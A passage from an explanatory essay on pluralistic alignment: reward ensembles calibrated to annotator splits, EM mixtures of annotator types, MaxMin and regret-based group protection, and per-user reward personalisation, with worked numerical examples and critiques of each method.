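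In both versions, mixing the criteria lowered the share, so the method detected the conflict without being given any information about it. The level of the share is harder to interpret, because 0.53 indicates mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other. A developer with one dataset therefore couldn't tell from the share alone whether the labels mixed several criteria.

The annotators in the experiment also followed different instructions, which is closer to Farah and Gil's problem than to a difference in values. The method would respond to either kind of difference, but it doesn't show which annotators disagree or why. It also treats the scores of two answers as independent, so it can't learn that people who like one gentle answer tend to like another. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that scoring answers by a low percentile of the predicted range made the reward model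 less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safety training, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) keep a single score but train it to reflect how much people agree. They asked a Llama 3 model for ten judgements of each training pair and required a larger score gap when the judgements were closer to unanimous. A 10-to-0 vote adds 1 to the required gap, an 8-to-2 vote adds 0.6 and an even vote adds nothing.

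Three human annotators then estimated, for each of 150 test pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On the 106 pairs with several acceptable answers, the correlation between their estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44, it stayed at about 0.80. This is a modest gain on a small test, and the annotators were guessing how other people would vote.

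Padmakumar and colleagues describe the extra gap as a cardinal measure of how strongly the group prefers an answer. I think it measures agreement instead, because ten people who all slightly prefer the same answer produce the largest possible gap, and ten people who care deeply but split evenly produce none.

### Several reward functions that match the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with an ensemble, a set of weighted reward functions. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

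Suppose 60% of annotators prefer gentle feedback to blunt feedback. Training on a single pooled reward with a weak KL penalty would push the policy strongly towards the gentle answer. A calibrated ensemble could contain one reward function that scores the gentle answer higher, with weight 0.6, and another that scores the blunt answer higher, with weight 0.4. The developer trains a separate policy on each, so one of the policies reflects the minority's preference.

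Halpern and colleagues prove that with more answers, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for a single prompt with known win rates. Approximate calibration takes relatively few functions, for the same reason that a small poll can represent a large population. If each of k functions could copy the preferences of a randomly chosen annotator, the average squared error on a pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions it would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, however many annotators there were.

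Because annotators' preferences can't be copied directly, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward function at a time, training each on the errors that remain. They report lower calibration error than the best possible single deterministic reward. But a deterministic reward predicts that everyone prefers the same answer, so its squared error on a 60-to-40 pair is at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict the 60% exactly, although it doesn't provide separate policies.

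Halpern and colleagues avoid sorting people into groups because, they argue, preferences depend on context and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Their method therefore needs no annotator identities, but it can't recover which tastes occur together in the same person. An ensemble built from the two York tastes would be perfectly calibrated to the labels from Leeds, even though nobody in Leeds wants the gentle, long feedback or the blunt, short feedback it would offer.

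An ensemble could also contain a function that reflects extreme views. Halpern and colleagues score each function by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and they prove that removing the worst outliers worsens calibration only slightly. This protects against views that nearly everyone rejects, but it can also remove a function that represents a consistent minority. Suppose 10% of annotators disagree with everyone else on every pair. A function that matches the majority disagrees with a random annotator 10% of the time, and one that matches the minority does so 90% of the time. If a developer removed every function with more than twice the lowest possible disagreement, the cutoff would be 20% and the minority's function would be removed.

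### Choosing which policy answers

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use an ensemble. The system can show several answers or combine them into one; it can let the user choose a policy; or it can draw a policy at random according to the weights.

Random draws preserve variety across the population, which can be valuable for stories or images, but they don't match answers to people. If each policy in the 60-to-40 example always writes its preferred answer, a user gets the kind of feedback she prefers 52% of the time on average (0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4). If the system always gave gentle feedback, 60% of users would get what they prefer, and if everyone could choose, all of them would. The developer might still favour random draws because they sometimes give the minority the feedback it prefers, but that involves weighing the minority's gain against the majority's loss.

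Kim, Zhang and colleagues proposed population-proportional alignment in a 2026 conference paper. The method is meant to give each group influence over the policy in proportion to its share of the population. The survey by Halpern and colleagues lists it among methods for representing several perspectives.

Anonymous comparisons limit how large each group can be. If an answer loses to some alternative 60% of the time, at most 40% of people can rank it first. In the earlier example, where 51% ranked three answers A, B, C and 49% ranked them B, C, A, the limits are 51% for A, 49% for B and zero for C. The groups' shares must add up to 100%, and so do these limits, so each share must equal its limit. A policy that matches its probabilities to the shares of first choices would write A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time, whereas a pooled reward ranks B first.

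This rule defines a group as everyone who shares a favourite answer. It ignores that the 51% rank B second while the 49% rank A last. It also treats each prompt separately, so two people can be in the same group for a question about poetry and in different groups for a question about religion. A developer who defined groups by country or religion would get different proportions.

### Sorting annotators into types

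When a developer knows which labels came from the same person, a mixture method can find types of annotator without being told who belongs to which. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to replacing an election that has a single winner with one that has several. Chidambaram and colleagues adapt DPO in this way, using a standard technique called expectation-maximisation (EM):

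1. Make several copies of the starting model, one for each supposed type, and assume that all types are equally common.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable her choices are under each copy, and use this to estimate the probability that she belongs to each type.
3. Train each copy with DPO on everybody's labels, weighting each annotator's labels by the probability that she belongs to that type. Update the estimated size of each type.
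4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and the first type's copy gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 80% while the second type's copy gives each 40%. After one label, the probability that she belongs to the first type is 67%. After three labels, it is 89%. Her labels then count with a weight of 0.89 in training the first type's policy and 0.11 in training the second's.

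The developer also has to choose the number of types. If 5% of annotators have unusual tastes and the developer allows only two types, the model will probably group those annotators with a larger type. Allowing more types gives them a better chance of having their own policy, but leaves fewer labels for training each policy.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Separate policies do not settle what to do for a user whose type is unknown. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one policy for all users. As Chidambaram and colleagues describe it, the method learns several reward models and trains the policy to maximise the lowest of the groups' rewards.

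Suppose a policy has to choose between two answers, and separate Bradley-Terry models give these scores:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| People who want detail | 5 | 3 |
| People who want warmth | 1 | 2 |

The lowest score is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the method chooses B. But the labels don't determine the zero point of either group's scale. If we add 10 to both scores for the people who want warmth, their model predicts the same choices, but the people who want detail now have the lowest scores, and the method chooses A. To say which group is worse off, a developer has to compare the groups' levels of utility, which Sen distinguished from comparing gains and losses.

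Chidambaram and colleagues use regret instead. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from its own best policy minus the average reward it gets from the shared one. They train the shared policy to minimize the largest regret of any group, with a KL penalty. In the example, the people who want warmth lose one point under A and the people who want detail lose two under B, so this rule chooses A. Adding 10 to one group's scores no longer affects the choice because it raises both of that group's average rewards equally.

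The result still depends on the unit in which scores are measured. If the people who want warmth had the same preferences but chose three times as reliably, their score gap would be 3 instead of 1, and the rule would choose B. A group could therefore get more protection because its members labelled more carefully. Neither rule gives larger groups more weight, so a group of 20 people counts as much as a group of 20,000 if the developer recognises it as a group. Dividing people into groups differently can therefore also change the result.

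### A reward for each person

Developers could go further and give each user her own reward. Nobody provides enough labels to train a whole reward model, so personalised methods share most of it between people. In one approach that Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey, each person's reward is a weighted sum of common components:

rᵢ(x,y) = wᵢ₁r₁(x,y) + wᵢ₂r₂(x,y) + … + wᵢₖrₖ(x,y)

The method trains the components on everyone's labels and estimates user i's weights from a few of her own. If the components are detail and warmth, a handful of choices can roughly show how she trades one against the other. Other methods learn a short numerical description of each user and use it to adjust a shared model.

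In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one language model to follow opposite preferences. The model learns opposing responses to each dilemma in their dataset, such as a cautious one and a risk-taking one, each paired with a description of the preference it should follow. Later, a short history of a user's choices can replace the description.

Researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on dilemmas whose options were labelled as expressing one of two contradictory preferences. On multiple-choice questions, the model matched the requested preference 77% to 79% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on one side of the dilemmas, and 87% after ordinary fine-tuning on both. Training on the two sides as a pair raised this to 89%, so most of the gain came from including both preferences in the data. The results show that one model can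 learn to follow contradictory preferences, which is easier than working out what a real person wants from a few inconsistent choices.

### What personalisation avoids

If Ana gets long explanations and Ben gets short ones, the developer doesn't have to decide whose preference is stronger. Each person's reward can have its own zero and unit, because the policy only has to rank answers for that person. This helps with private matters such as length, tone or the choice of examples.

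Personalisation helps less when an answer affects someone other than the user. Suppose a manager who likes blunt messages asks for help telling an employee that her work is poor. A personalised model would write a blunt message, but the employee has to read it. A separate reward function for the manager represents his preferences, but the developer still has to decide how much the employee's interests should count.

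Even when no third party is involved, people may not benefit from getting what they choose. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. Someone who consistently prefers answers that agree with her politics would teach the model to agree with her. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* proposes small ensembles as a partial remedy. A model with a limited number of shared perspectives can reflect disagreement without adapting to every individual, and it can show a user answers from several perspectives.

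This reply is strongest when the system shows those answers. If users can pick one policy and keep it, someone can still choose the perspective that always matches her own, and the developer has only reduced the number of perspectives available. Developers could instead personalise length and tone but hold factual claims fixed. Two people would then not get different facts, but there would still be a choice about which facts to mention, and students who needed the Pell Grant disagreed with users who didn't about that choice.

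A new user has given no labels, so the model also needs a default. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for several types of user should maximise their average reward. A developer who adopts that default has to put the types' rewards on a common scale before averaging them.
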